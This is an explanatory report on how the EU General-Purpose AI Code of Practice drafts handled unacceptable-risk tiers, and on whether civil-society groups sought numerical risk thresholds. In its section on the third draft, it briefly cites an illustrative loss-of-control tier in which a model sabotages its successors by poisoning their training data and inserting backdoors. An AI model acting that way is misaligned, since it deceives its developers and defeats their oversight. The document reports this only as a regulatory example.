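# Civil-society pressure for quantitative risk thresholds in the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

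## The Code of Practice and what a numerical risk threshold would be

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document on how developers of large AI models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can handle a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is for "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

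While independent experts were drafting that chapter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and other civil-society groups asked for risk limits that were stricter and that outsiders could measure. Some wanted the acceptable amount of risk stated as a number. They got part of what they asked for, because the final chapter requires providers to define measurable levels and justify them. But providers choose the levels and may state their risk estimates in words. The debate involves several different kinds of numbers, and much of the confusion comes from mixing them up.

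### What the AI Act demands, and of whom

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies its heaviest duties on models only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to establish in advance, the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of computer arithmetic).

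A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by using the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it must amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be supplemented with benchmarks of what models can do.

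These rules determine which models the duties cover, not how much risk a covered model may carry. A provider that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations takes on obligations but has not broken any limit. Newcomers who hear of "thresholds" in the EU rules can easily mistake 10^25 for a safety limit, because it is the one prominent figure in this part of the Act.

The obligations are in Article 55. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four: to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, to assess and mitigate systemic risk, to report serious incidents and any corrective measures, and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The whole dispute is about the second, because a provider cannot know when it has mitigated enough without some idea of how much risk is allowed to remain.

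The Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only partly explain what a numerical risk threshold would be. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to propagate at scale along the value chain, the line of firms that build on a model and pass it on. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so widely or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, fundamental rights, public security, people's health or safety, or society at large.

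These definitions do not set an acceptable level of risk. They name the two quantities that a numerical limit would need, probability and severity, but give no values for either. The Act does require measures against systemic risk to be proportionate to the risk, so greater risks call for greater effort, but this does not limit how large the risk may be. The breadth of the definition of systemic risk also makes a numerical limit harder to set. Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but it is much less clear what to count for damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

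### Who wrote the Code

EU product law normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical rules that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* why the legislators did not use them here. The study of AI safety was young, few firms had practices that could be standardised, and the duties were to apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, too soon for the usual procedure. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, encourages and facilitates them. A code must cover the obligations of Articles 53 and 55, and its signatories report regularly to the AI Office on how they carry it out.

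The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts (the Drafters) as Chairs and Vice-Chairs of four working groups. The first group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered the rules for models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment; Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, the group on technical mitigation; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on how companies should govern the risk. The nine Drafters who led these three groups are the named authors of the Safety and Security chapter.

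The Code of Practice process began on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants and a public consultation. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of responses up to that draft.

| Stage | Date | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | closed September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
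| Second draft | December 2024 | 336 |
| Third draft | March 2025 | no separate figure |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | |

The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the Code, reports a total of more than 1,600 written submissions, with over 1,400 participants and 40 workshops. If that total includes the 1,117 in the table, nearly 500 came in later, most of them presumably on the third draft. Under the Act, the Code should have been ready by 2 May 2025, but the Drafters finished it about ten weeks late.

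Civil society had a role in the process, but not a guaranteed one. The European Commission's *Recital 116* provides for the AI Office to consult civil-society organisations "where appropriate". About 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. Individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants, and model providers 4 per cent. Attendance is a poor guide to influence, however, because the providers also had their own workshops with the Drafters. Caroli expected the most relevant exchanges to take place in those workshops, since the providers would have to carry out the rules. She also expected civil-society groups to push for stricter measures and providers to call many of the measures unfeasible.

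### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Commission, the Code creates no obligations beyond those already in the Act. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other adequate means that it does. The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list.

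The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission has said that for Signatories it will focus on monitoring whether they follow the Code, which should give them less paperwork and more predictability, the main benefits of signing. However, the Objectives of the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could still, in principle, find that a Signatory had breached the Act even if it followed every measure.

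The Code does not bring a presumption of conformity, although some commentary says it does. In EU product law, that presumption means a regulator must treat a product as compliant unless it can show otherwise, and under the Act only harmonised standards bring it. Caroli wrote in late 2024 that the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". She said this would have effects similar to a presumption of conformity, although it could not legally be called one. The Code has received a finding of adequacy, which is different from general validity. A Signatory's daily dealings with the AI Office may still feel much the same as they would under a presumption of conformity. The Drafters described the Code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard exists.

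A numerical limit in the Code would have bound only signatories, and a provider that disliked it could have declined to sign and made its own case for compliance under Article 55. But if the largest companies had accepted the limit and the Commission had found it adequate, it would have been an obvious standard for judging other providers.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A hypothetical numerical risk threshold might require that the probability of a given model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people stay below 1 in 10,000 in any one year.

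Such a rule is based on a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a company or a society is prepared to accept. Most people never write their tolerance down. The rule itself is a quantitative risk threshold. It turns the tolerance into a limit with a number for probability and a number for severity, and it stays the same from one model to the next. A risk estimate is a judgement about one model, for instance that its yearly probability of causing such an event is 1 in 30,000. Anyone can compare the estimate with the threshold and see that the model passes.

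A provider can have a numerical risk estimate without a numerical threshold, or a threshold without a numerical estimate, and the distinction matters under the Code's final wording. The Code requires every Signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. A word cannot be compared with a hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000. Percentages could be, but a provider can calculate them precisely without stating what figure would stop a release. Even with a limit, a numerical estimate may not settle the matter. If the estimate runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, the limit falls inside that range, and somebody has to decide whether to treat the risk as acceptable despite the uncertainty. A safety margin, the allowance for error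 and change, is meant for such cases.

A single limit can also allow a model with a higher expected death toll than one it rules out. Suppose one model has a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of causing a million deaths, and another has a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of causing exactly 1,000. The first passes the invented limit with an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, while the second fails it with an expected toll of 0.2. A serious scheme would need a series of limits, with lower permitted probabilities for larger disasters. It would also need a rule for the combined risk from multiple models. If twenty models are each exactly at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes such an event in a given year is about 1 in 500.

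The limit could instead be written as a capability threshold. In another invented example, no provider may release a model if, in a supervised trial with harmless materials, more than 5 per cent of untrained volunteers using it complete the laboratory work that a biological attack would require. Both limits are numerical, but the 5 per cent measures success in a test, while the 1 in 10,000 refers to harm in the world.

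What is gained is plain enough. A provider can run the trial before release, an outside evaluator can repeat it, and neither needs to guess how many people in the world want to commit mass murder. What is lost becomes visible when one writes out where the yearly probability comes from. For rare events it is roughly a product:

yearly probability ≈ attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success kills at least 1,000

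Suppose that 20 people a year try, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards and finishing the work, and that one success in 20 kills at least 1,000 people. Multiplied together, these give an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, exactly at the limit. If the number of attempts doubles, the risk doubles and the model exceeds the risk threshold, although trials of its capabilities give the same results. If the provider halves the chance of success by blocking dangerous requests more reliably, the risk falls by half, but a trial of the model without its safeguards would not show the change. Such a trial helps estimate only part of the chance that an attempt succeeds, and neither of the other two numbers. It also does not cover other routes to the same death toll, such as an attack on a power grid, so a provider working with capability thresholds needs a separate one for each kind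 of danger it can think of.

A capability threshold also depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. Whoever chose 5 per cent rather than 20 must have made assumptions about attackers, safeguards and consequences, and judged the remaining danger tolerable. Setting a risk threshold requires stating those assumptions, so that others can dispute them, while a capability threshold can be set without stating them. But stating them is useful only if they are better than guesses. If nobody can estimate the number of attempts to within a factor of a hundred, the 1 in 10,000 figure looks more exact than it is, whereas the trial at least measures something, despite what it leaves out.

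## How the drafts treated unacceptable risk

All three drafts of the Code required each provider to name a level of risk that it would treat as unacceptable, but none gave a number for acceptable risk. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Drafters changed the terms in which providers could define that level and whether levels had to be comparable across providers.

### The first draft: an "intolerable" tier

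The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the Drafters called "light in detail", appeared on 14 November. Section IV set out the rules for models with systemic risk, and Measure 7 required every provider to adopt a Framework, the standing document on how it manages those risks.

A provider would define an unacceptable level of risk in its Framework in steps. It would first identify the pathways by which its model could produce a systemic risk and the probability of harm from each (Sub-Measure 9.1). It would then list the dangerous capabilities and tendencies that could open those pathways, with an indicator for each (9.2), and sort them into "tiers of severity" (9.3). At least one tier had to mark the point at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". Under Measure 12, the provider would match safeguards to the tiers,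 aiming at least to keep risk below the intolerable level.

This procedure used probability only at the start. Sub-Measure 9.3 based its tiers on capabilities and tendencies, not likelihoods, so a provider could estimate the chance of a biological attack and never use the estimate to define its intolerable tier. The result would be closer to a capability threshold than to a risk threshold. The Drafters seem to have noticed the problem, because they asked stakeholders whether "severity" was the right word when the Act defines risk as probability combined with severity. They also asked "What will those tiers of severity be?" and whether a standard or a consensus was already forming, which suggests that they had not yet ruled out tiers common to all providers. Stakeholders had two weeks to reply.

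The rules for proceeding with a model were looser than the word "intolerable" implies. Sub-Measure 14.1 required the provider to set out when it would stop developing, withdraw or delete a model. Sub-Measure 14.2 required it to set out when it could still proceed, either because it had better safeguards or through "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". Read literally, this let a provider release a model that had failed the provider's own test, so long as it argued that the benefits were large enough. The provider would have had to include the analysis in the model report it sent to the AI Office, but it did not need the AI Office's agreement. Sub-Measure 14.3 only required the provider to say when it would seek outside input or authorisation.

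A sentence in the drafting principles came closer to setting a limit on probability. For severe risks, the Drafters considered using several indicators at once, so that providers would have to mitigate the risk or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of it occurring, but they did not say how rare. The phrase was still in the second draft but not in the third.

### The second draft: a common scale, "where possible"

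The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third draft general purpose AI code practice published* (2025). The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced "tiers of severity" with "risk tiers" and "intolerable" with "unacceptable". Its main provision, Measure 4.2, had the strongest wording on comparability in any of the three drafts.

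Under Measure 4.2, a provider had to describe and justify tiers for every systemic risk it identified, including at least one unacceptable tier for each. The minimum list had five risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. The provider could define its tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, the scale and type of use, or a mixture of these. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a provider could have set a numerical risk threshold but was not required to.

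Two further sentences limited this freedom. Where possible, the tiers were to be on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". To that end, providers were to align their tiers with best practice and international approaches and to follow any guidance from the AI Office, "including but not limited to the choice of unacceptable level of risk". The AI Office, a public body, could therefore have set the limit by issuing guidance on how much risk was unacceptable. But it had no duty to do so, and without such guidance each provider would choose its own level.

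For example, under Measure 4.2, Company A could have defined its unacceptable tier for biological weapons as a model that can guide a novice through the necessary laboratory work, and Company B as a model that adds more than ten expected deaths a year. Both definitions fit the list of permitted terms, but they don't show which company is stricter. To put them on the common scale, someone would have had to convert Company A's capability threshold into expected deaths. Alternatively, the AI Office could have told both companies to use the same unit, but that would have removed the choice Measure 4.2 gave them.

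A model that reached an unacceptable tier when tested without safeguards might still qualify for release with them, because the tier could describe the risk "in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations". Measure 4.3 required the provider to justify why it expected its safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, with a margin of safety. Measure 10.10 called for a "considerable" margin to allow for capabilities that tests had missed, improvements after release and general uncertainty. Neither measure specified how large the margin had to be.

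Under Measure 8.2, providers could estimate the risk in numbers or words, "as appropriate", before comparing the result with their tiers under Commitment 9. Measure 11.1 listed "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" on a model's behaviour among the safety measures to consider, but these were optional, and a guarantee about behaviour does not set a limit on the harm that may follow.

The second draft was firmer than the first in that it no longer presented cost-benefit analysis as a way for a provider to exceed its own risk limit. A provider that had decided not to proceed could reverse that decision by adding safeguards and then showing, through a new assessment, that the risk was below the unacceptable level (Measure 13.2). The Drafters still encouraged providers to consider a model's benefits when justifying a release, and Measure 13.1 left room for other conditions and processes,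 so the change was as much in emphasis as in the rules. They also made clear that providers did not need an outside body's permission and only had to disclose whether they would seek outside input.

### What the performance indicators measured

The second draft had three levels. Commitments stated the aim, measures described how to pursue it, and key performance indicators (KPIs) gave a figure for tracking whether a provider had done so. The Drafters called the KPIs preliminary and asked for comments. The draft's safety part contained more than twenty numerical targets, which could give the impression that the Code was already moving towards quantitative limits on risk.

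KPI 4.2.1, part of the measure on unacceptable risk, was the percentage of identified risks for which the provider had defined an unacceptable tier and explained the choice. The target was 100 per cent. The indicator did not limit how much risk those tiers allowed. A provider that identified the five listed risks but set tiers for only four would score 80 per cent. Adding a tier for the fifth would raise its score to 100 per cent, whether it drew the line at ten expected deaths a year or at ten million.

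KPI 4.3.1 was even easier to satisfy. It counted the tiers for which the provider had either described safeguards or stated that none yet existed, so a provider with no safeguards could have scored 100 per cent by saying so. Other indicators measured effort. Providers other than small firms were to spend 10 per cent of their research hours on exploratory safety research (KPI 10.7.1). For the highest risk tiers, the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's full capabilities were to reach 75 per cent of those spent on the provider's largest internal non-safety project (KPI 10.4.1).

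The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had no KPIs. In its list of commitments, the Drafters wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that KPIs should not be expected in the final Code. They removed most of the indicators on evidence and testing because they considered them "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could meet the letter of a target and miss its purpose. The target in KPI 10.1.1, for example, was an average of two forms of evidence from outside the model itself, which a provider could have met with a hasty literature review and a hasty market analysis. The Drafters also objected to counting engineering hours, which they thought insufficient and unsuited to the size and structure of many providers.

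The drafters' summary of changes to the measure on unacceptable risk gave no reason for dropping KPI 4.2.1. Under that indicator, a provider could have set its unacceptable tier so high that no model would ever reach it and still scored 100 per cent. Removing the indicator did not close this loophole, because providers still chose the height of the tier. The measure itself contained the duty to define an unacceptable tier, so advocates of numerical limits lost little when the indicator was dropped, and far less than when the common scale was removed.

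### The third draft: measurable tiers without a common scale

The legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) reported that the third draft came out on 11 March 2025 and described it as a move from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations, which gave providers flexibility in how to achieve the Code's aims. Providers also had flexibility over the result itself, because they decided how much risk was acceptable.

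Measure II.1.2 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced the term "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for the rules a provider uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A provider needed such criteria for every systemic risk it identified, but it needed tiers only for the types of risk selected in Appendix 1.1. The Drafters explained that stakeholders had found tiers unsuitable for some other risks.

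Where tiers were mandatory, they had to be "measurable", a word absent from Measure 4.2, and at least one still had to represent unacceptable risk. Providers could now also define tiers in terms of model propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), harmful outcomes and "quantitative estimates of risk". A provider could therefore cite explicit wording if it wanted to set its limit as a yearly probability of a given harm. It also had to explain how it would recognise an unacceptable risk independently of the tiers, which would help if a danger arose that no tier covered.

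The Drafters added a stricter requirement for providers to justify their tiers. For each tier, the provider had to explain in detail how it had chosen it and how the tier related to a harmful outcome, for instance by describing a scenario. This helps reveal some of the assumptions that a capability threshold can leave unstated, but a provider can describe in detail how harm could come about without saying how likely it is.

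The draft included two illustrations, which the Drafters presented to show the structure of a tier, not to endorse the content. In the first, a model becomes unacceptable once it can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no greater cost than human experts. Before reaching that tier, the provider would need very strong security, which, according to the illustration, does not yet exist. In the second, on loss of control, a model sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors. Each tier describes something observable, at least in principle, but neither contains a probability or a number of victims, so "measurable" evidently did not mean numerical.

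The Drafters deleted the common scale because, they wrote, it "contradicted the flexibility" providers had to define tiers in different ways. The case of companies A and B shows that the two did conflict, but the Drafters could have limited flexibility instead of giving up comparability. The second draft had asked for a common scale only where possible, so the requirement would not have applied where units could not be sensibly converted. The Drafters could also have kept the scale and narrowed the choice of units, at least for risks such as biological weapons, where deaths are an obvious measure.

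The third draft weakened the role of AI Office guidance. Measure 4.2 of the second draft would have required providers to follow the guidance, including on the unacceptable level itself. Measure II.1.2 of the third draft dropped the reference to the unacceptable level and required the criteria to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international institutions or groups of experts, "or AI Office guidance where available". The "or" can be read as letting a provider rely on expert practice instead. However, the third draft's preamble has Signatories recognise that the Code is to be interpreted "in accordance with any European AI Office" guidance. It would therefore have been unclear whether a provider could ignore official guidance on acceptable risk, but the provider would have had an argument that the second draft did not give it.

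The third draft loosened its predecessor's rules on limits but pushed harder for numerical risk estimates. Measure II.4.1 told providers to state their estimates in quantitative terms "where possible and appropriate". For the selected risks, providers were to make their best efforts to use numerical indicators that tracked progress towards their tiers. The draft's examples of possible results included "an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses". Where numbers were inadequate, providers could describe the risk in words, as long as they could still compare the estimate with their own acceptance criteria. Because each provider measured its model against its own limit, two providers could both report a 1 per cent chance of €10 billion in losses and reach opposite conclusions about release while each complied with its own Framework.

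The Drafters also doubted how much could be estimated. The second draft asked providers to forecast when their models would reach each tier. The third asked for forecasts only for tiers that depend on capabilities, because stakeholders had argued that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. That argument also applies to risk thresholds, since a probability of harm is a forecast of an outcome.

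Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, commented on the draft in *EU AI Act* and welcomed Measure II.1.2 for "more process transparency for release decisions". The measure did offer this transparency, since the AI Office would learn how a company had decided what level of risk was unacceptable, but the company would still make that decision itself.

### A complaint about the word "appropriate"

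Within days of the third draft, Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* (2025) made a different criticism, that the Drafters had put off the hardest questions by calling for "appropriate" measures without specifying them. The magazine counted 107 uses of the word in the Safety and Security section. The figure is plausible because a hand count of roughly the first third of the section, up to Measure II.4.11, finds about 49, including "appropriately" and "inappropriate".

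The raw number of uses of "appropriate" means little, because many are harmless, such as the instruction to choose a suitable research method. Others affect the limit itself: Measure II.1.2 defines the unacceptable tier particularly by the absence of "appropriate" safeguards, so the tier's strictness depends partly on what counts as appropriate.

Inference Magazine warned that this vagueness would give the regulator too much power. It said a junior official might one day read "appropriate" far more strictly than the Drafters intended and delay training with endless tests. It compared this with radiation protection, arguing that loosely specified duties to be "prudent" had led Britain to over-regulate by a factor of 100. Critics of AI companies worried instead that providers would use the same latitude to set lenient criteria for themselves. Both fears have a basis in the text, because the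 provider writes the criteria and the AI Office then judges whether they are good enough, with no agreed figure to constrain either of them.

The magazine described a hypothetical test in which 100 copies of a model try to order the parts for a nuclear fusor, a small fusion device, and six succeed. It asked whether the developer should pause training, and whether the answer would change if 60 succeeded. The magazine said it knew of no toolkit that could settle such questions, and it accepted that answering them in the Code might lock in the wrong rules. It therefore did not conclude that the Drafters should simply have picked a figure.

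The table compares the three drafts on the unacceptable tier.

| Draft | Who sets the tier | In what unit | Comparable across providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | The provider, though the Drafters asked stakeholders what the tiers should be | Severity of dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk | Not required |
| Second, December 2024 | The provider, following any AI Office guidance, including on the unacceptable level | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale and type of use, or a mixture | Yes, "where possible" |
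| Third, March 2025 | The provider, in line with recognised best practice or any AI Office guidance | Any measurable tier, based on capabilities, propensities, outcomes, scenarios, expected harm, numerical risk estimates or a mixture | Requirement deleted |

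## The case for stating acceptable risk in numbers

A group that wanted a numerical limit could have asked the Drafters to write one into the Code, to leave the AI Office to set one, or to require each provider to choose and publish its own. Almost all the requests that civil-society groups published during the drafting were instead for a stricter process, with more outside testing and less room for companies to judge themselves. Support for a numerical limit is much harder to document, and none of the main groups seems to have published a figure that it wanted in the Code.

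### A mostly confidential record

Most of what stakeholders told the Drafters is not public. The AI Office collected comments on the first draft through an online survey that closed on 28 November 2024, and it promised to keep the answers confidential. The form is available in COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). For each measure, respondents chose one of four ratings, from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly unchanged. They could then give reasons, suggest improvements and propose a key performance indicator.

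The survey allowed up to 2,000 characters for answers on transparency and copyright, but only 500, or about 80 words, for those on the list of systemic risks and on risk identification. That is too short for a serious case for a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe, but a group could upload a separate paper at the end of the survey and also publish it.

Some respondents published their comments. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital-rights group, posted its answers to the September 2024 consultation, and ACT (2024), an industry association, posted its answers to the November survey. The consumer organisation BEUC released *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) two days after the deadline for comments. Model providers marked their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* "CONFIDENTIAL", but it is public in the German parliament's lobby register.

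The public documents are therefore a small and self-selected part of more than 1,600 submissions. The record is probably thinnest for the last months, when the Drafters settled the final wording. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that experts in the working groups complained that the Commission lacked transparency from about the time of the third draft. A group that adopted or dropped the idea of a numerical limit in May 2025 may have left no public record of it.

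### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute does not appear to have asked the Drafters for a numerical limit in any published submission. This is weak evidence about what it wanted, because it could have asked in a confidential answer or at a meeting. But a claim that the institute campaigned for a number in the Code needs evidence other than its published requests.

What it did publish is either older or more general. More than a year before work on the Code began, two of its staff, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, urged the AI Act's negotiators to agree on a strong Act that would steer development away from growing harms. A profile of the institute that accompanies its biweekly newsletter on the Act, Risto Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, lists the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons as its two priorities for Europe.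 These are too broad to settle the matter.

General calls for quantitative safety guarantees, like the optional ones in the Code's second draft, would not settle how much risk is acceptable. A developer could guarantee that its model will refuse all but one in a million requests of a certain kind even if no one has decided how many deaths are tolerable.

One indirect sign from after the Code's publication is a brief by Torchio and Goodger, in which they thank experts from the institute and from Pour Demain, a think tank, for their contributions. They ask that the next revision give the AI Office interim Model Reports before release, restore protection for whistleblowers and widen the list of systemic risks, but they do not ask for a numerical limit. The views are Torchio and Goodger's own, however, and experts who help with a brief do not decide what goes into it.

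### A survey on limits set by a third party

The institute's researchers came much closer to the question in an academic survey published on 14 November 2024, the same day as the Code's first draft. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how well 27 safety measures would work. Three of the six authors worked for the institute. A fourth, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, also worked on the Code, though the authors state that the survey was unrelated to it.

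The researchers invited 303 people, chosen for their publications, professional roles or conference work, and 76 completed the survey. Of these, 41 per cent were academics and 39 per cent worked for non-profit organisations. Only six came from industry, less than half the share the researchers had aimed for. Each respondent rated every measure against four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

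One of the 27 measures, "intolerable risk thresholds", would have a third party such as a regulator or standards body set red lines for risk or model capabilities. Companies would have to be ready to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one. Between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts, depending on the kind of harm, agreed that this would be effective. Uuk and colleagues therefore include thresholds among their eight recommended priorities, though incident reporting (70 to 91 per cent) and independent audits before release (62 to 87 per cent) scored higher.

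The survey is only partly relevant to the argument for numbers, because a red line can be either a probability of harm or a description of what a model can do. An expert who wanted a ban on models that can design a pathogen would have agreed with the measure, and so would one who wanted a limit of 1 in 10,000. In both cases someone other than the company draws the line, whereas in the first draft each provider defined its own intolerable tier. A workshop that the researchers held in California in June 2024, before the main survey, had led to a similar view that many safety measures stop working if only the providers control them.

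The percentages need careful interpretation, even as evidence for outside limits. The researchers told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, implemented well by companies and overseen by a competent regulator. These assumptions remove much of what people disagree about. In their comments, several experts doubted that a company would stop when its competitors did not, and some feared that thresholds would become a box-ticking exercise. Uuk and colleagues also warn that experts who think a measure would reduce risk do not necessarily want it adopted.

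The figure for feasibility is weaker still. According to the paper, 97 per cent of the experts considered such thresholds technically feasible, but this counts everyone who did not select "not feasible", and only 24 of the 76 commented on the feasibility of any measure. Several of the comments on thresholds were about how hard they are to define, especially for bias and effects on democracy. The experts were more hopeful about thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for attacks on infrastructure. Uuk and colleagues themselves list defining intolerable thresholds as a subject for further research.

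*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports a larger survey, conducted between August and October 2024, of how far 166 experts agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. The researchers noted a growing interest in thresholds, but they also considered it unclear which ones would be appropriate and how anyone should set them. Many experts would have agreed with a colleague who told the Drafters in late 2024 that somebody should set limits, but there was no agreed figure to propose.

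### What the other groups asked for

Of the groups involved, SaferAI, a French organisation that specialises in risk management, does the work that fits best with numerical limits. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given in August 2025, its founder Campos (2025) said that SaferAI had been developing quantitative risk models for cyberattacks that use AI, and that the Code had largely improved on SaferAI's framework for managing risk. SaferAI does not appear to have published a submission to the Drafters, and its models would in any case estimate risk rather than set a limit on it.

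ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, published its views twice. *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024) covered, among other subjects, the list of systemic risks and how to evaluate them. In its later comments on the first draft of the Code, ALLAI wanted every provider to answer what it called "Question 0", whether a system should exist at all. It asked for the same safety requirements for small firms as for large ones. It also objected to the phrase "best-in-class evaluations" as too vague, and wanted references to specific frameworks, benchmarks and techniques. Such references would help outsiders verify the testing, but not the amount of risk.

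One of ALLAI's objections conflicts with the idea of a numerical limit. The first draft had singled out "substantial" systemic risk for special attention, and ALLAI wanted the word removed because systemic risks "cannot be stratified into degrees of significance". A numerical threshold does stratify them, by making a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster acceptable and a 1 in 5,000 chance unacceptable. ALLAI instead wanted providers to be obliged to decide against developing or deploying a system that posed a systemic risk, which is close to zero tolerance and stricter than what the advocates of numerical thresholds wanted.

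Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in a statement on its website that the third draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, with fewer risks covered and weaker protection for whistleblowers. She welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to avoid independent assessment, and she hoped that regular updates would strengthen the Code over time. She raised a general concern about limits, saying that the draft drew mainly on what companies already did and so would help them comply without raising the standard much.

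The Ada Lovelace Institute, Pour Demain and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, also signed *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission about the third draft. The letter covers fundamental rights and the protection of children and does not mention numerical limits. Its sixteen signatories, both organisations and individuals, were stating shared concerns and noted that each of them was also arguing in detail about other parts of the Code. The lack of numerical limits in the letter is therefore not evidence of what any one signatory had asked for elsewhere.

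| Group or authors | Main published request | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues (three from the Future of Life Institute) | Red lines for risk or capability, drawn by a third party | Closest to a limit set by the AI Office, but no number |
| SaferAI | No public submission known | Unclear |
| ALLAI | "Question 0", clearer testing rules, equal duties for small firms | Stricter process |
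| Ada Lovelace Institute | Independent assessment, information before release, regular updates | Stricter process |
| Pour Demain and The Future Society | Mandatory assessment of risks to rights and children (joint letter) | Stricter process |

### The dispute over which risks count

Many civil-society groups concentrated instead on which risks a provider must assess. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that the first draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Liberties, a civil-liberties network, wanted the Code to deal with bias and fairness. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, asked for large-scale violations of fundamental rights to be listed as systemic risks. CAIDP later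 warned that the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act", according to its summary of its comments.

The signatories wrote the joint letter because the third draft had moved several risks, including those to fundamental rights and from sexual abuse material, into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". They argued that this let providers choose whether to investigate those risks. Outside evaluators would then examine only the risks that the provider had picked, and firms that built products on the model might never learn about the rest. The signatories also rejected the explanation that the new approach would ease compliance by building on companies' existing safety frameworks. By their count, only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material.

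A numerical limit would have come too late in the procedure to help these groups much. It affects only the risks that a provider must assess, and the third draft required tiers only for the risks on its main list. If assessing discrimination is optional, a provider can avoid even a strict limit on it by choosing not to assess it. The experts in the Uuk survey had also pointed out that such harms have no obvious unit of measurement. A group working on discrimination therefore had good reason to fight over the list first and leave the calculation of catastrophic risks to others.

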